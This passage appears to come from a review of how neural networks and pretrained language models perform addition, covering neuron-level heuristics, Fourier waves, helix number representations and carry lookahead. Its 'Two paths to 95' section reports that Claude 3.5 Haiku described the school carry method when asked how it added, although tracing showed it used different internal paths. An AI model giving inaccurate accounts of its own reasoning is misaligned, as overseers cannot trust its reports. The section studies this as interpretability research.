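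Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, object that extra zeros make the training questions unlike the test questions. They keep the questions the same and change some of the answers. With a set probability, the network has to give the remainder for a larger modulus, $Kq$, instead of the usual $q$. For example, if the terms add up to 2,000 and $q=257$, the sum wraps seven times and leaves 201. With $K=6$, the modulus is 1,542, so the sum wraps only once and leaves 458. The original answer can still be calculated from the larger remainder, since 458 − 257 = 201.

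With 16 terms modulo 257 and 100,000 training examples, this method gave the exact answer 93.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.8 per cent for the method with extra zeros. With a million examples, the figures were 99.4 and 63.8 per cent. Accuracy fell on harder sums, to 53.8 per cent for 64 terms modulo 433 with a million examples.

Kikuchi and colleagues attribute the benefit of both methods to fewer wraps, but an earlier result from Saxena and colleagues does not fit this explanation. Their method worked about as well when they replaced the zeros with another fixed number, such as 160 for modulus 257. Repeating 160 reduces the number of terms that vary but not the number of wraps, so the two methods may make the task easier in different ways. Neither paper examines how the trained networks add.

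These sums are as narrow a task as adding two numbers, and the successful methods do not broaden the training. Most of them, like the methods that fixed multiplication, give the network a simpler problem or an intermediate result to learn first. Ordinary two-number addition already includes simpler problems, because many random sums need no carry and few need a long chain of carries. Putting spaces between digits is an exception, because it changes where the network computes rather than what it learns first.

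## What pretrained language models do when they add

A pretrained language model can add two small numbers in a single pass, giving the sum as its next token without writing any steps. Researchers have studied this computation inside GPT-2-XL (2019), GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B and Phi-2 (2023), and Claude 3.5 Haiku and several Llama 3 models (2024). Even the latest of these studies, from July 2026, used Llama 3 models, so the findings may not hold for models released in 2026.

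### The neurons behind an answer

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic, using 100 questions for each of the four operations. In the circuit they found, at each number's position, the first MLP adds information about the number, such as whether it exceeds 100 or ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy the numbers and the operator to the equals sign. Addition needs six heads and multiplication needs 20. Three heads serve every operation, and each carries information about only one token, so the two numbers first interact in the later MLPs. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards.

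In those later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) are enough to preserve most of the correct answer's score. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into five types.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Results from 240 to 270 |
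| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | Both numbers leave 2 after division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits appear in certain places | Results that end in 64 |
| Identical numbers | The two numbers are equal | Favours the answer 0 in subtraction |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons depend on only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers. Others depend on both and directly raise the logits of matching answers. For 226 − 68, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 leaves many candidates. If a second neuron favours results that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 match both. A third neuron that favours results with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would single out 158.

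A neuron received a rule's label if at least 60 per cent of the questions that activated it most strongly fit the rule. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation fit at least one rule. The standard is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to the rule "the first number is even" would still reach about 50 per cent.

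### Removing the neurons

To test the labels, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that shared a rule. Accuracy on questions that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, a larger drop than on questions that did not fit it. In a second test, they removed neurons whose rules matched a particular question. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

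These results show that the labelled neurons produce the answers, but not that they work as separate rules. In the modular adders that Yip and colleagues analysed, each neuron responds most strongly to sums near its own position on the circle. Removing the neurons around one position should therefore harm nearby sums most, even though the whole group performs a single calculation.

The model's mistakes are better evidence that it uses a collection of rules. When Llama3-8B answered incorrectly, the question matched more neurons on average than when it answered correctly, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The model therefore had relevant rules for these questions, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak.

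Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the rules through published versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training, starting at step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, and ending at step 143,000. The final set of neurons built up gradually. On average, the neurons that lasted until the end accounted for 79 per cent of what all the rules contributed at each stage. Removing matching neurons hurt performance throughout, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

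However, even the fully trained Pythia-6.9B gets only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right with numbers up to 300, whereas Llama3-8B gets 97 and 96 per cent right. Pythia's training record therefore doesn't show whether an accurate model's rules develop in the same way.

### Symbols, words and code

The way a question is written can change whether a model answers it correctly. Llama-3-8B solved 75 per cent of multiplications written in symbols, 97 per cent written as Python code and 65 per cent written as word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether this model and two smaller Llama models use the same neurons for all three forms.

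They ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each of the three forms. The three lists overlapped most in the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Once the lists included about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, keeping only the shared neurons in these layers almost preserved the correct answer's score in addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons quickly lowered the score, while removing random ones had little effect.

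Naganna and colleagues then took questions that a model got right in one form but wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

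A simpler explanation for the high success rate is that the transfer may just insert the finished answer. The copied values come from a run on the same numbers, and nearly four-fifths of the labels on the shared neurons concern the result. The transfer does show that the later layers encode answers in much the same way for every form, but the original error could have occurred earlier, for example when attention fetched the numbers.

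The neurons' roles were also similar but not identical across forms. For addition, 54 per cent of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same types in all three forms, compared with an average of 31 per cent over the four operations.

*A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a wider kind of reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 into February. It seems to use the same "addition module" for several tasks that resemble addition. Months form a circle of 12, so a network trained only on this task could add directly on that circle.

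### Two paths to 95

*Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a method for tracing how a model produces a single answer. It replaces the MLPs with a more readable approximation made of "features", each of which responds to a recognisable pattern, and then maps how the features affect one another. For 36 + 59, the map of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

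This method needs no separate carry step. A pupil adding 6 and 9 writes 5 and carries 1 to the tens, whereas Haiku's estimate of the whole sum already includes the carry. The estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the correct sum for the last digit to determine the answer.

When Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the method it described. According to them, the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic separately, as training adjusts its weights until the answers are right.

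The feature that combines a 6 and a 9 is also active in texts with no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, because the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good causal evidence for the last-digit path. The map is less direct evidence because it describes an approximation of the model.

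### Size and last digit as waves

Zhou and colleagues had already found a similar split in GPT-2-XL after further training on addition. They read the model's provisional answer at each layer. At layers 20 to 30, it was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum. For 15 + 93, some parts of the model gave higher scores to all numbers near 108, while others gave higher scores to all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The MLP in layer 33, for example, gave higher scores to even numbers.

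In a Fourier analysis of the logits, slow waves indicate the approximate size of the answer, and fast waves, with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, indicate its last digit. Zhou and colleagues removed one kind of wave at a time from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. Without any removal, the model scored 99.7 per cent.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
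| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was often off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. These errors fit Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly performs the modular addition.

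The evidence for attention's role is weaker. Removing the fast waves from both attention and the MLPs does far more harm than removing them from either one, so the MLPs must also supply information about the last digit. Attention also copies the two numbers to the final position, so filtering its output may damage the copies before the model adds them.

Zhou and colleagues found fast waves with similar periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, which had no further training on addition but were given four worked examples in the prompt. Of the wrong answers, 93 per cent of GPT-J's and 73 per cent of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's wrong answers were too, but Zhou and colleagues could not examine the internals of those two models. The errors alone are weak evidence for waves, since someone who forgets to carry from the units column is also off by 10.

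### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for these waves in the vectors that represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models scored 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent. The proposed formula for the vector of a number $a$ is

$$h_a \approx C\,B(a)^{\top},\qquad B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big].$$

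The matrix $C$ maps these nine values to a vector of the model's full width. With a single circle, the numbers would lie on a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the four-circle version a helix.

To test whether the models use this shape, the researchers replaced the first number's vector with the one the fitted helix gives for a different number, and measured how far the logits moved towards the new sum. At the best layer of GPT-J, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the real vector. The helix's circles without its line had 82 per cent, and a polynomial with nine terms had 37 per cent. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect, so the result doesn't come just from having nine adjustable terms.

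They divide GPT-J's addition into three steps. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine these helices into one for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. The table shows how much of the model's behaviour the main parts account for.

| Part of GPT-J | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 of 448 attention heads | 84% of the effect of all the heads |
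| 11 of 28 MLPs | 95% of the effect of all the MLPs |
| 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total | Correct answers to 80% of prompts |
| The same neurons, with fitted waves as their inputs | About 75% of the performance with their real inputs |

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock. They could show that it takes in helices for the two numbers and produces a helix for the sum, but not how the MLPs multiply the waves. The Pizza also starts with waves for each number and ends with waves for the sum, so the name "Clock" is looser here than in the debate about small networks, where it means a particular way of multiplying.

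They also examined why a model would use circles when the numbers already lie roughly on a line. A straight line fitted GPT-J's representations of numbers almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers are so close on the line that small errors matter, whereas the circles with shorter periods keep them well apart.

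However, all four circles repeat every 100 numbers, so they cannot distinguish 95 from 195. The model needs the line or some other signal to do that. Many of the late neurons promote answers in a pattern that repeats every 200 numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest this pattern may help separate such pairs.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. If the low answers came from failing to carry, the units digits should add up to 10 or more especially often in those cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this. They attribute the errors to the last step, in which the model gives similar scores to numbers 10 apart. This is consistent with a model that gets the last digit right but the size of the answer wrong.

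### One mechanism or several

All these studies found some parts of a model that indicate the size of the sum and others that indicate its last digit. Nikankin and colleagues describe individual neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the waves that neurons receive as input, and both descriptions can apply to the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave of period 10 that peaks at numbers ending in 8. If the activation function passes on only the top of the wave, the neuron responds only to those numbers, so it looks like it follows a digit-pattern rule. Similarly, a wave of period 5 can produce a remainder rule, and a wave of period 100 can produce a range rule.

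Some neurons do not fit this explanation. Llama3-8B has a neuron for subtractions whose result is divisible by 8. The numbers 0 and 100 have the same position on the four circles, but only 0 is divisible by 8, so the circles alone cannot produce this rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that some neurons in Llama3-8B behave unlike those they found in GPT-J. Their helix for the sum also explains less in Llama3.1-8B, and they think this model probably uses a modified method.

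Llama3.1-8B also adds far more accurately than the other two models. The compact description therefore fits the most accurate model least well, whereas in the small modular adders, generalisation came with a compact structure. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, especially as Llama also has a different kind of MLP. Still, the best evidence for a Clock in pretrained models comes from models that get about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong.

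Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves found by Zhou and colleagues are real but consider them only part of a larger mechanism. Their list of rules does not exclude a shorter description in another basis, as the case of modular multiplication showed, but nobody has found one that predicts both the right and the wrong answers of these models. The helix represents numbers compactly, but how the models add them remains unexplained.

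### Carries in longer numbers

An estimate and a last digit are enough when the whole answer is one token. For longer answers, the model also needs the carries, and *The Lookahead Limitation* reports that pretrained models use only the next digit position to predict them. In two-number addition, that position determines the carry unless its digits sum to 9.

This shortcut fails more often on longer numbers. A model that treats the carry as zero whenever the next column sums to 9 gets about 60 per cent of random twenty-digit sums wrong, a far higher rate than for five-digit sums. The shortcut is also less reliable when more numbers are added at once. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to 3, so the carry from the next column is uncertain whenever that column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. This happens in three cases out of ten, compared with one in ten when adding two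 numbers.

Looking one digit ahead is also a kind of estimate, because it uses only the most significant of the remaining digits. It is more like Haiku's size path than like the three-valued carry of Quirke and colleagues. Even the one-layer adder of Quirke and Barez could usually carry one column further.

When a model splits numbers into groups of three digits, the next group to the right nearly always determines the carry, because two random groups sum to exactly 999 only once in a thousand cases. The model then has to judge whether that group's sum reaches 1,000. An estimate is enough for 735 + 590, but not for 735 + 265. Models with one token per digit have easy sums but are often uncertain about carries. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention Gemma-2-9B as one such model and say that it must need additional steps to combine the digits.

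### Explanations for the contrast with small networks

Nikankin and colleagues note that the procedures people use depend on separating a number into digits, while the models they studied combine several digits in one token. They think models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions. Tokenization could explain why they found no column-by-column addition, but it cannot explain the absence of a compact algorithm in general, because the modular adders of Nanda and colleagues also received each number as one token and learned an exact rotation.

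Nikankin and colleagues also suggest that models learn simple rules early in training and then keep strengthening them, so they may get stuck with their first strategies. This fits the gradual build-up in Pythia-6.9B, and it fits Varma and colleagues' expectation that such models would have many competing circuits. Nikankin and colleagues leave open whether regularisation, such as weight decay, would help.

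Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that they multiply two sets of neuron values together, whereas GPT-J and Pythia use simpler, ungated MLPs. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that gating lets Llama use algorithms that the other two models lack. Gating cannot be the source of the heuristics, though, because Nikankin and colleagues found the same kinds of neurons in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark add that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms, and that a model may combine a Clock with other methods.

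Zhou and colleagues instead credit pretraining with giving models number vectors that make addition more precise. On this view, the heuristics would have to come from how a model learns to combine numbers rather than from how it represents them.
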